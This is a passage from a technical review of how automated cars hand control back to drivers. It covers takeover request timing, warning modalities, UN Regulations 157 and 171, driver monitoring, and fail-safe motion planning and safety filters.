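Constant watching is mainly a problem at Level 2. Bainbridge thought that people could not monitor for rare faults and that an automatic alarm with a sound should do it instead, which is close to what a Level 3 car provides. The Volvo result doesn't apply directly to Level 3 because those drivers received no takeover request. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that an alert would have made the drivers respond earlier, but they did not test one.

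Other mechanisms are likely to be worse at Level 3. A person who has been reading for an hour knows less about the traffic than one who has been glancing at the road, and has more opportunity to doze off. Bainbridge also asks who will notice when the alarm isn't working. An attentive driver at Level 2 may catch a failure that the monitor has missed, but a Level 3 driver is allowed to be looking at something else, so nobody may be aware of the danger if the alarm fails.

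Bainbridge's solution depends on how fast the failure develops. If the process can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and shut it down. If it fails within a few seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. Bainbridge advises against building the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

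## Designing the takeover request

A takeover request must get the attention of a driver who may be reading and prepare them to drive within a few seconds. The designer chooses when to issue it, which senses it appeals to, how it becomes more insistent, what it tells the driver and what the car does meanwhile. These choices depend on each other. For example, a loud alarm suits a blocked lane 5 seconds away, but it would needlessly startle a driver who is still a minute from a motorway exit.

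### When to issue the request

The best timing depends on what the designer wants to improve. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest to a request 3 seconds before the hazard but took over most safely with 7 seconds' notice. In another, drivers understood the traffic situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. At 130 km/h a car covers 253 metres in 7 seconds and 578 metres in 16, so the longer notice is possible only for events that appear in map data or another outside source.

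As in the BMW experiment, drivers who are given more time use part of it before they act. Zhang and colleagues, citing an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, give average takeover times of 1.14 seconds with a 3-second time budget and 3.04 seconds with a 7-second one. That left about half of the four extra seconds for the manoeuvre.

A system could also adapt the time budget to the driver. Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Drivers*, propose storing past takeovers with details of the driver, the task, the traffic and the reason for the request. For a new request, the system would find similar cases and reuse the budget from the one that went best. If the new takeover went badly, it would correct the stored budget:

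corrected budget = reused budget + (new takeover time − takeover time in the earlier case)

If the earlier driver had 8 seconds and responded in 3, and the new driver responds in 5, the corrected budget is 10 seconds. The correction helps only at the next request. The method also treats a quick response as a sign of a good takeover, so a slow driver could be given a budget based on a fast driver.

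When no similar case exists, the proposed system defaults to 4 seconds. Mostafavi and colleagues attribute this figure to the United Nations lane-keeping rules, but they misread them. Under those rules, the warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds, and the driver gets at least 10 seconds before an automatic stop. The 4-second default is too short to copy because it would leave an average driver 1.3 seconds for the manoeuvre.

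### Sound, vibration and visual alerts

Visual alerts work poorly on their own. In *The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers' Response Time*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) pooled 60 articles on driving warnings in general. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average response times divided by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation were one second, a g of 0.98 would mean responding about a second sooner.

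| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, compared with no warning | 0.98 | 0.34 to 1.61 |
| Vibration, compared with no warning | 0.77 | 0.22 to 1.32 |
| Vibration, compared with a visual warning | 0.74 | 0.11 to 1.37 |

Visual warnings had no statistically significant benefit over no warning. Drivers responded faster to sound and vibration together than to warnings that used only one sense. Adding a visual signal shortened response times a little more, but that difference may be due to chance. The intervals are too wide to show whether sound is better than vibration.

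*Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, found that vibration and other touch signals generally worked better than visual ones for takeover requests, particularly when drivers were busy with a visual task. Combining touch with signals to other senses could work better than touch alone. Drivers often responded faster to signals felt in the hands than to those felt through the seat, but this depended on the circumstances. A driver holding a book won't feel the steering wheel vibrate, so a Level 3 car also needs to signal through the seat, the seat belt or a brief tug of the brakes.

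Yang, Deng and colleagues warn in *The Effects of Multi-modal Takeover Request on Distracted Drivers’ Takeover Performance* that drivers can easily miss the usual combination of a dashboard symbol and a chime, especially when other sounds compete with it. The car can reduce that competition by muting its own speakers, but it can't mute a driver's headphones.

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* notes that visual signals can carry a lot of information but lose much of their effect if the driver is looking elsewhere. A sensible request therefore uses sound and vibration to get the driver's attention and a visual message to explain what to do.

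### Two-stage warnings

A two-stage warning system first tells the driver that a takeover is coming and later issues the request. The early notice gives drivers time to put down what they're holding and look around before they have to take over. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* argues that most research on single warnings has judged the warnings by the resulting takeover and neglected how drivers prepare for it.

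Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h and its map shows a lane closure 2 kilometres ahead. The car could give notice immediately, 55 seconds before the closure. To leave room for the ten-second wait and a full stop, it must issue the takeover request no later than 524 metres before the closure, which is 41 seconds after the notice. In that time a driver might well go back to reading, so a later notice or an earlier request is probably better.

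The extra stage adds alerts to every journey, so drivers have more chances to learn to ignore them. When an obstacle is first seen at 200 metres, there is also no time for two stages.

### What to tell the driver

*The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* cites earlier work in which drivers took over faster when a cue told them what to do, while more information about the hazard improved their awareness of the situation, as judged from their eye movements. With 5 seconds left, "brake" is probably more useful than "lane closed ahead", but with 30 seconds left, the second message lets the driver look for a gap and decide what to do.

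An explanation matters most when the driver can see nothing wrong, for instance when a sensor fails on a clear, dry motorway.

Speech can explain the takeover request without drawing the driver's eyes to the dashboard, but even a short sentence takes about 2 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 72 metres. Phone calls can also interfere with it, and the driver has to understand the language. It is better to begin with a tone and vibration, then add speech.

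Directional cues are quicker because a sound or vibration on the left can indicate a position without words. But it could mean either that the danger is on the left or that the driver should steer left, and a driver who guesses wrong steers towards the hazard. The car may also be wrong about the direction if it raised the alarm because its software might have misread the scene. An alarm without a direction is safer in that case. An instruction to change lanes needs even more certainty, because the next lane has to be empty.

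### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations lane-keeping regulation turns these choices into a fixed order of events. The table applies it to a planned event, the exit where the driver plans to leave the motorway. The example assumes that the car is travelling at 130 km/h, the driver never responds, and the car doesn't slow down while it waits for a response.

| Time since the request | Distance covered | What happens |
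|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | A visual signal starts, together with sound, vibration or both. The car's entertainment screens switch off. |
| 4 s at the latest | 144 m | The warning becomes more insistent and now includes vibration or another signal to the sense of touch. |
| 10 s at the earliest | 361 m | The automatic stop begins. The warning changes again and the hazard lights come on. |
| About 19 s | 524 m | The car is stationary, after braking at 4 m/s². |

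The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit. For an unplanned event, the same steps start when the car detects it, but the car may brake sooner if a hazard is close or a failure is severe.

Drivers can also trigger a takeover request by unbuckling the seat belt, leaving the seat for more than a second or switching on the indicator.

The visual message has to include a picture of hands and a steering wheel, and the manufacturer may add text. The picture shows the driver what to do but not why, so giving the reason is optional. It also leaves out the first thing the driver should do, which is look at the road.

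The regulation allows a first signal without vibration, but on the evidence above, a designer would do better to use both sound and vibration from the start when the hazard is close. An average driver acts within 3 seconds, so a signal that arrives at 4 seconds mainly helps slower drivers. A milder first signal makes sense when the driver needs to take over for a distant exit.

The car keeps driving throughout the request. It also has to run whatever the driver will need, such as the wipers, lights and demister, and it should avoid starting a lane change that would overlap with the handover. The rule that entertainment screens must switch off removes one distraction, but it covers only the car's own displays. A driver can still watch a phone, and handheld devices delay takeovers the most.

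Once a takeover request starts, it ends only when the driver switches the system off or the automatic stop begins. If a rain shower triggers a request and passes 3 seconds later, the driver still has to take over. This rule prevents requests from switching on and off repeatedly, but it also means that a driver who ignores a false request will end up in a car that is stopping on a motorway.

### Is ten seconds enough?

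Most awake drivers can take over within 10 seconds if they believe they need to. According to Zhang and colleagues, Walch and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and concluded that 10 seconds seems adequate, while an earlier review found that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver. A driver who needs longer can still take over while the car is braking, which adds another 9 seconds from 130 km/h.

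The time the car spends braking gives slow drivers a further chance to take over. For the older drivers who had been reading, whose takeover times averaged 4.33 seconds, the log-normal distribution used earlier implies that about 1.2% would need more than ten seconds, when braking begins, but only about one in 16,000 would need more than 19, when the car comes to a standstill. If 10,000 cars each issued one such request a day, about 120 would start braking with an awake driver on board, and on most days at most one would come to a standstill. A driver who took over after 14 seconds would find the car doing 72 km/h. However, the estimates for the longest takeover times are guesswork, and the distribution leaves out drivers who are asleep.

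The experiment with the 60-second countdown is weak evidence that drivers need much longer than ten seconds, because its drivers knew they had a minute. They took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds, and at that pace most of them would not have taken over before the stop began.

A more serious objection is that takeover time measures only how long the driver takes to make a first deliberate input. A driver who grabs the wheel after 9 seconds has responded in time but may still not know what is in the next lane. Drivers' awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds' notice, which supports waiting longer before handing over control, at least when the car has a choice.

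Ten seconds can also be too long. A driver who hasn't reacted to sound and vibration by then is quite likely to be asleep or ill, and the car may have driven 361 metres with a fault it has already detected. Stopping earlier would be better for that driver, but the car can't easily distinguish them from someone who is reading and slow to respond.

Ten seconds is a reasonable minimum wait before an automatic stop, but a poor estimate of how long a driver needs to get ready. The regulation sets no maximum wait. For a planned event, the manufacturer can issue the request 20 or 30 seconds earlier with little drawback. For an unplanned one, slowing down during the wait helps more than waiting longer. The right wait also depends on where the car would stop, since an unnecessary stop on the hard shoulder is far less dangerous than one in a live lane.

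Manufacturers may soon have to defend the figure with their own data. According to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the new United Nations rules for automated driving systems depend more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in service.

### Warnings at Level 2

A Level 2 driver is already responsible for the car, so the system can stop helping without waiting for the driver to accept control. United Nations Regulation 171, which covers these systems, requires a car that detects it has passed one of its limits to alert the driver immediately and end its assistance in a way the driver can manage. If the car detects a limit ahead, it must notify the driver with "appropriate lead time", which the regulation does not specify in seconds.

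Driver inattention triggers most of the timed warnings in Regulation 171, whether or not anything is wrong with the car or the road. The next table gives the latest permitted time for each step in the original 2024 text, counted from the moment the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel. The rules apply above 10 km/h.

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s (10 s if the driver is watching the road) |
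| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s (20 s) |
| Alert to resume unassisted control at once | 13 s | no separate limit |
| Automatic stop begins | 18 s | 25 s (30 s) |

This is much stricter than the older Regulation 79. Mütze (2024) explains in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that cars approved under it checked only for hands on the wheel. They could wait 15 seconds before the first warning and a minute before the system switched itself off. A car at 120 km/h travels 2 kilometres in that minute.

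Mütze, who works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, still considers 5 seconds of looking away too long. He cites a study of everyday driving in which glances of more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The European Union's separate rules on distraction warnings normally allow 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h. The case for a shorter limit is strong, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to notice hazards that the car has missed. But a 2-second limit would presumably produce many more warnings, and some drivers would start to ignore them.

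Later amendments have relaxed the rules on keeping hands on the wheel. The first series, listed as adopted in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), allows some systems to skip the hands-on request and start manoeuvres themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records a second series in June 2026. Regulators adopted it alongside the new rules for automated driving systems, so it will probably take effect at about the same time, in early 2027.

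ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that the second series permits a car to overtake without the driver's confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and hands on the wheel on other roads. The main safeguard is a check that the driver is looking ahead. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative had reservations because hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the system might bring Level 2 too close to automated driving.

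ETSC objects that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. According to the introduction to Regulation 171, current monitoring cannot directly detect this. The Volvo track tests support the objection, because drivers crashed while looking straight ahead, and an eyes-on request would not have helped them. They needed a warning about the obstacle, which a Level 2 car can give only if it detects the obstacle.

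### How requests fail

Several failures leave signs in recordings of the car and the driver.

| Failure | Signs | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Late request | Emergency braking begins before the request or just after it; drivers brake hard and don't check their mirrors | Brake automatically and look for the cause of the delay |
| False request | Drivers take over, change nothing and switch the automation back on; they respond more slowly each time | Raise the alarm threshold, or slow down first and ask only if the problem persists |
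| Unnoticed request | Drivers don't look up until the warning becomes more insistent | Add vibration and mute the car's speakers |
| Hands before eyes | Drivers grip the wheel before looking at the road, then steer sharply and correct | Check where the driver is looking before handing over the steering |

In an experiment in *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, the takeover request came late, after the car had drifted 1.5 metres off course. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car of ordinary width would already be over the line. The drift reached about 2.8 metres on average before drivers stopped it, whether or not they had been busy with another task.

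The same experiment shows that how quickly drivers grip the wheel is a poor measure of a successful takeover, because they need longer to make the car safe. Drivers put their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds on average when they had no task, and after 1.9 to 2.6 seconds when they had one. They took 4.2 seconds to bring the car back to a safe position without a task, and 5.0 seconds if they had been reading the news.

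The recorder that the United Nations requires in Level 3 lane-keeping cars is too coarse to capture most of this. It logs each takeover request and its reason, emergency manoeuvres, and the driver's overrides, but it records times in whole seconds and may be off by a second. The log can show that emergency braking came before a request, but it can't reliably distinguish a 2-second takeover from a 3-second one. The required entries also don't include where the driver was looking.

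## Checking the driver and returning the controls

Before a self-driving car asks the driver to take over, it has to check whether they can respond at all. Once the request has started, it has to check whether they are ready to steer. Detecting hands on the wheel isn't enough, because the driver may not have looked at the road yet.

### What the sensors measure

Most driver monitoring uses a camera that faces the driver, often with infrared lighting so that it works at night. Software locates the face and eyes in each image and estimates where the driver is looking, how far the eyelids are open and which way the head points. A blink takes a fraction of a second, so eyelids that stay closed for seconds suggest sleep. Head direction is a cruder measure of attention than gaze, because a driver can face the windscreen while looking down at a phone, but the software can still estimate it when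 sunglasses hide the eyes.

A camera with a wider view can also detect the driver's posture, such as whether they have reclined the seat or turned round to a child. Some cars detect hands with a touch sensor in the steering wheel rim. Others measure the slight twist that hands normally apply to the wheel, but this method can miss a light grip or register a weight on the wheel as a hand.

In their review, Liang and colleagues compare such signals as predictors of takeover time. They rate steering and pedal sensors as widely validated, since these show directly whether a driver is in a position to act. They describe gaze as a strong predictor of a delayed response but consider the evidence still emerging, and cameras work poorly in bad light or when something blocks the eyes. Steering and pedal sensors have nothing to measure while a driver is reading, so before a takeover request a Level 3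 car has to rely mainly on the camera.

### A mind elsewhere

Cameras can't show what a driver is thinking about. In the Volvo track tests, a gaze monitor would have classified nearly all the drivers who crashed as attentive.

Heart rate, sweating and brain activity may reveal more than a driver's visible behaviour. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) note that these signals can change while the behaviour stays the same. They measured all three in a simulator while people took over control because of either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle. Before the takeover, the drivers had no task, held a conversation or did a memory exercise. The type of hazard affected the takeovers most, and manoeuvres were longer and more variable for pedestrians. The tasks affected driving less, and the body and brain signals varied less consistently with the task.

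The simulator study by Liang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Denser traffic led to harder braking and sharper steering. A memory task had no significant effect on either, although it shortened the minimum time to collision. A system that monitors only the driver therefore misses much of what determines how a takeover will go. Neither study tested handheld devices, so these results don't conflict with the finding that holding a phone slows people down.

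Movement disturbs the readings of heart rate and sweat sensors, and many of these sensors have to touch the skin, so Liang and colleagues advise designers to treat them as optional.

### Is the driver available?

While the car is driving itself, the United Nations lane-keeping regulation requires the driver to be available, which is much less than being attentive. At least two separate signs must each have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, a conscious movement of the head or body, and an input to a control that only the driver uses. A person absorbed in a film can easily meet this standard, and Level 3 automation is meant to allow this.

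If the car can't confirm two signs, it must warn the driver immediately. The warning continues until the driver responds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must request a takeover within 15 seconds of the warning starting. The table shows the latest permitted times for a driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h just after showing both signs. The times are based on the car waiting the minimum ten seconds after the takeover request before it begins to stop.

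| Time since the last signs | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | The warning starts | 1.1 km |
| 45 s | The takeover request starts | 1.6 km |
| 55 s | The automatic stop begins | 2.0 km |
| 64 s | The car is stationary | 2.1 km |

The car can drive itself normally during this time, so a sleeping driver is dangerous only if something else goes wrong. If an anomaly occurs 20 seconds after the driver falls asleep, the car may still rely on the driver to take over, even though the driver can't respond.

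Manufacturers can use shorter intervals, though a stricter monitor will probably raise more false alarms. A monitor that wrongly classed the driver as unavailable in 1% of half-minute periods would give 1.2 unnecessary warnings an hour. The regulation requires manufacturers to justify their choice of signs with evidence and to demonstrate the system to the organisation that tests the car for approval, but it sets no minimum accuracy.

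### When control passes

During a takeover request, the regulation applies a stricter test. A driver who takes hold of the wheel gets control only if the car also confirms that they are attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the rear-view mirrors, or turning their head mainly towards the driving task.

A driver can also take control by deliberately overriding the system. The table shows how the rules apply to several actions.

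| What the driver does during a request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Holds the wheel and looks at the road | Hands over control |
| Holds the wheel while looking at a phone | Keeps driving and continues the request |
| Holds the wheel and steers with enough force for long enough | Hands over control |
| Holds the wheel and brakes harder than the car | Hands over control |
| Brakes harder than the car without holding the wheel | Slows as the driver demands, but keeps steering |

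The fifth case matters because stamping on the brake is a natural reaction to an alarm, and if the car gave up the steering at that moment, nobody would be steering.

The force needed to override the steering must depend partly on whether the driver is attentive. A manufacturer can therefore require a firmer push from a driver who isn't looking at the road, which makes it harder to take over by accident while reaching for a dropped phone. The car may weaken or ignore any input that would cause an imminent collision, such as a startled driver's swerve towards a lorry. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay the handover until the danger has passed.

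The attentiveness check is still quite easy to pass. One sign of attentiveness is enough, and under the regulation the manufacturer defines how long a driver has to look at the road. A brief glance might satisfy a lenient definition, but the driver would learn little from it about the next lane. A good design would require a longer look when there is time for one.

### Budgets for fast and slow drivers

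If a car could predict how long its driver will need to take over, it could set the time budget to that time plus a takeover buffer for the manoeuvre, as Liang and colleagues propose.

After each takeover in their simulator, the researchers asked drivers how much more or less time they would have liked. From the answers, they derived a buffer of 6.35 seconds for predicted takeover times of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds for longer ones. They suggest that the fastest drivers wanted more time because they had rushed.

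The table applies this rule to two invented drivers at 100 km/h, the speed in the experiment.

| | Fast driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted takeover time | 2 s | 7 s |
| Takeover buffer | 6.35 s | 5.30 s |
| Time budget | 8.35 s | 12.30 s |
| Distance at a steady 100 km/h | 232 m | 342 m |

If the car recognises a blocked lane 250 metres ahead and makes the request at once, the fast driver has enough time but the slow one doesn't. If the car braked steadily at 1.2 m/s², it would take 12.3 seconds to cover the 250 metres. It would also slow to 46 km/h by the end, which would make the driver's task easier.

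The rule has an awkward jump at 3 seconds. A driver who needs 3.0 seconds gets a budget of 9.35 seconds, while one who needs 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. Liang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the drivers' preferences, which avoids the jump:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 s

This gives 7.9 seconds for the fast driver and 12.2 for the slow one.

The evidence for adapting the budget is limited. The rule matched drivers' preferences with an average error 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds. But the drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, so a longer fixed budget might have done just as well. Also, nobody in the experiment drove with a budget that adapted to them.

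The United Nations rules also leave little room for adapting to the driver. For a planned event at 100 km/h, the car must already request a takeover 374 metres ahead to allow for the ten-second wait and the stop. Covering that distance takes 13.5 seconds, which is longer than either budget in the example. For an unplanned event, the car can't control when the request comes, so it can adapt mostly by changing how early and how hard it slows down.

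The car also needs to predict how long it can keep driving by itself. *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation* (De Campos, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built to predict this from features of the route ahead, including the type of road, its lane markings and its bends. The work was part of Mediator, a European research project on comparing the driver's fitness to drive with the automation's and recommending which should drive. The test car could show a countdown to when its automation would become unfit. The system had no live weather or traffic data, so the countdown would work better for a motorway exit than for a sudden downpour.

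### How well models predict a takeover

An adaptive budget depends on an accurate prediction of takeover time. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* describes a research project that used such predictions in a prototype for keeping drivers attentive. The predictor, a neural network called DeepTake, uses data from the ten seconds before a request.

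*DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) tested the network with data from 17 people aged 18 to 30 in a basic driving simulator. The drivers wore eye-tracking glasses and a sensor for heart rate and skin conductance. Each went through 45 events, some of which were false alarms or hazards without an alarm.

| What DeepTake predicted | Number of classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the driver would take over | 2 | 96% |
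| Takeover time (under 2.6 s, 2.6 to 6.1 s, or over 6.1 s) | 3 | 93% |
| Takeover time in narrower bands | 5 | 77% |
| Quality of the takeover, judged by sideways movement | 3 | 83% |

The 93% accuracy is of limited use for setting a time budget because the classes are so wide. For a driver in the middle class, the car would have to allow for 6.1 seconds, which gives a budget of 11.4 seconds under the rule above. The slowest class has no upper limit, so no budget can be set for it. Narrower classes would help, but accuracy fell to 77% when Pakdamanian and colleagues tried them.

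The results may not apply to owners of Level 3 cars. The researchers told the drivers to stay attentive because drivers were responsible for safety even when the car was driving, an arrangement closer to Level 2. DeepTake's inputs also included questionnaire answers and the distance to the hazard, which is available only after the car detects the hazard.

Mistaking a slow driver for a fast one is more dangerous than the reverse. If the slow driver in the example got the fast driver's 8.35 seconds, only 1.35 seconds would remain after the first input, and Liang and colleagues consider one second the bare minimum. The reverse error gives the fast driver about four seconds more than necessary, which is mostly an inconvenience. A system should therefore base the time it allows on the slow end of its prediction.

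SafeSCAD uses the predictions more cautiously. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a controller that classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, based on the predicted time and quality of a takeover and the car's speed. If the driver isn't fully attentive, the controller can give alerts or slow the car down. Its designers look for settings that balance risk against annoyance and lost time. They also plan for the car to lower its rating of the driver when the sensor data fall in a range where they haven't verified that the network's predictions are robust.

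Calinescu and colleagues consider DeepTake accurate enough for this purpose because the car can still stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond. That seems reasonable for alerts, though they could become a nuisance. If DeepTake made a prediction every ten seconds, a 4% error rate would mean about 14 wrong predictions an hour about whether the driver would respond. This reasoning depends on the automatic stop, so it wouldn't justify relying on a prediction instead.

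A newer approach tries to predict the driver's movements. *Driver-WM* (2026) notes that two people with the same predicted takeover time can behave very differently, since one may take over smoothly while the other hesitates or overcorrects. The response also depends on what the car does, and may differ between sudden braking and a gentle slowdown. The model therefore uses the traffic outside to predict the driver's posture, hand movements and attention over time. A car could in principle use such predictions to choose the manoeuvre its driver is likely to handle best, but they would have to be accurate for drivers and situations the model was not trained on.

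### Sharing the steering

Even a driver who is ready can steer badly if the car releases the steering abruptly. Suppose the car is holding its lane and the driver pushes the wheel to the left. The steering motor resists until the push is strong enough to override it. If the motor then stops at once, the driver is still pushing hard enough to overcome it, and the wheel turns further than intended.

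Shared control avoids this by letting both act on the steering while the car's influence fades. In a simple version, the torques (turning forces) add up:

total torque = driver's torque + w × car's torque

The weight w starts at 1 and falls to 0. The car's torque often works like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the car has chosen:

car's torque = stiffness × (car's chosen angle − actual angle)

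With an illustrative stiffness of 0.4 newton metres per degree, a driver who holds the wheel 10 degrees from the car's choice has to resist 4 newton metres at first. That falls to 2 when w is one half and to nothing at the end. If w falls evenly over four seconds, the resistance drops by 1 newton metre per second, which gives the driver time to adjust. An abrupt switch removes all 4 at once. (The example leaves out the force from the tyres, which also pulls the wheel towards the centre.)

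When the driver and car are steering along roughly the same path, fading should reduce the driver's effort and make steering steadier, because the car corrects small errors while the driver gets used to the wheel. When their paths differ, the driver has to work against the motor and may not know why the wheel feels heavy. A simulator test should therefore measure both steering variability and workload, and include cases where the car is wrong.

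Disagreement between the driver and the car can be dangerous even when both plans are sensible. If the driver steers left around an obstacle and the car steers right, equal torques cancel out and the car goes straight into the obstacle. The same can happen in a car without a mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, if its software averages the two steering angles. One side needs priority, and after a takeover request that should normally be the driver.

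Whether fading is a good idea also depends on why the car requested a takeover. Before a motorway exit, the car can still detect its lane reliably and can support the driver for a few seconds. If the lane markings have disappeared or the software may have misread the scene, the automatic steering could pull the driver towards the wrong path, so the support should end quickly or not start at all.

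### Fading support and the ban on other assistance modes

The lane-keeping regulation allows a limited form of this. After the system switches off, a corrective steering function may stay active and gradually reduce its support, so that the driver gets used to steering again. The regulation doesn't specify how long this should take. Earlier research found that drivers' steering was still settling about eight seconds after a takeover, so that duration is a reasonable starting point for tests.

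However, the car must not switch automatically to another function that keeps steering or controlling its speed, such as the lane centring in a Level 2 system. The regulation gives no reason, but an obvious one is mode confusion. A driver who takes the wheel and feels the car still following the lane could easily believe that Level 3 is still on and go back to reading. Support that fades doesn't create that impression for long, because the car soon stops holding its lane unless the driver steers.

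The ban applies to speed as well as steering, so the car can't switch to cruise control either. If the driver has taken the wheel but hasn't yet put a foot on the accelerator, the car will begin to slow, possibly with traffic close behind. So the takeover message should also mention the pedals when there is time.

Emergency braking, stability control and other systems that act when a collision is imminent must stay on after the handover.

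## Braking and steering automatically

When a hazard is too close for the driver to take over in time, the car has to brake or steer by itself, but its normal driving software may be wrong. Engineers therefore add a second, simpler system that can overrule that software.

### A main system, a monitor and a simple controller

The main driving system plans where the car goes, often with neural networks that nobody can fully verify. A monitor checks each plan or command before the car carries it out. If the check fails, a simpler controller takes over. Engineers can verify this controller because it does so little, perhaps only braking the car within its lane. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) traces the design to the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a verified baseline controller.

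Because safety depends on the monitor and the simple controller, the main system can be as complicated as its designers like. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) proposes a checker that fits into existing planning software, so a manufacturer could change the planner and keep the checker.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent a collision. If the controller can only brake at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 64 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. If the switch comes at 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 47 km/h, even though the controller has worked perfectly. The methods below calculate whether the car can still avoid a collision, whereas the monitors described earlier estimate whether a scene is unfamiliar or dangerous.

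### Fail-safe trajectories

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, set out to guarantee what they call legal safety. A car is legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, explain the method, which runs again for every new plan:

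1. The main planner proposes a path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The checker calculates every place that those road users could legally reach in the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car could still avoid all of those places.
4. From that point, it plans an emergency path, the fail-safe trajectory. This must end in a state in which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
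5. The car follows the proposed path only if the checker has found such an emergency path.

If the checker does not approve a new plan, the car continues with the last approved plan, including the emergency path at its end. The car's safety follows by induction. A parked car is safe, and a car following an approved plan either gets a new one or still has the old one, so it always has a safe path to follow.

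Behind another vehicle, the car counts as safe if it keeps at least this distance, provided the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard:

safe distance = v² / (2a) − v₁² / (2a₁) + v × reaction time

Here v and a are the car's speed and maximum deceleration, and v₁ and a₁ are those of the vehicle ahead. If both can brake at 8 m/s² and the car reacts in 0.3 seconds, a car doing 130 km/h needs a gap of 61 metres behind a lorry doing 80 km/h. The car also counts as safe if it has room to swerve into the next lane.

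The proof assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view and that the car can follow the planned path closely. The planner also ignores vehicles behind the car in its own lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance. The guarantee therefore does not cover a tailgater hitting the car during an emergency stop.

Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, describes 127 experiments with a BMW on a fenced test site, at up to 54 km/h and in weather from heavy rain to sunshine. Some used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one run, the planner accelerated the BMW to about 36 km/h towards a foam car without reacting to it, and the emergency path stopped the BMW just in front of the foam car. The BMW stayed safe in every experiment. The moving vehicles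 were simulated, so the tests show little about whether the BMW would have detected real ones. Even if the 127 runs were a random sample of dangerous situations, zero collisions would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to 2.3%.

Pek also applied the method to recordings of a left turn, a lane change and a jaywalking pedestrian in the Munich area. In the left turn and the pedestrian scene, one of the planners ignored all other traffic. The checker still kept the simulated car safe, though it intervened more often and braked at up to 6 m/s² in the left turn. For the pedestrian scene, Pek first removed the assumption that people won't cross illegally in front of a car. Otherwise, the guarantee would not have covered someone who stepped into the road while looking at a phone.

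Pek and colleagues conclude that their technique can drastically reduce the number of accidents. That is plausible for accidents the car itself would cause, but a few recorded scenes can't show how large the reduction would be.

Other researchers have built the same check into different kinds of driving software. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every driving behaviour must supply a planned path and a fail-safe path, and a verifier tests the fail-safe path against the worst that other traffic might do. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the check to a language model that makes driving decisions, and calculates fail-safe solutions in parallel.

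### Safety filters

A fail-safe checker accepts or rejects a whole plan. A safety filter instead adjusts the command, and changes it as little as it can:

choose u to minimise (u − requested u)², so that the car stays in the safe set

The command u might be an acceleration or a steering angle. The safe set contains the states from which the car can always remain safe, so each state in it has at least one permitted command that keeps the car in the set. If the car starts in the set and follows such commands, it never leaves, provided the model of its motion is accurate.

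Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 72 km/h (20 m/s) and can brake at 6 m/s². The safe set consists of all combinations of speed and distance at which it can still stop:

distance ≥ v² / (2 × 6)

At 20 m/s the limit is 33.3 metres. The main system commands a constant speed, and the filter checks where the car would be half a second later. At 50 metres the car would still have 40 metres left, so the filter lets the command through. At 40 metres it would have only 30 left, so the filter brakes at 1.9 m/s², just enough to keep the car in the safe set. Half a second later the car is exactly at the limit and has to brake at the full 6 m/s².

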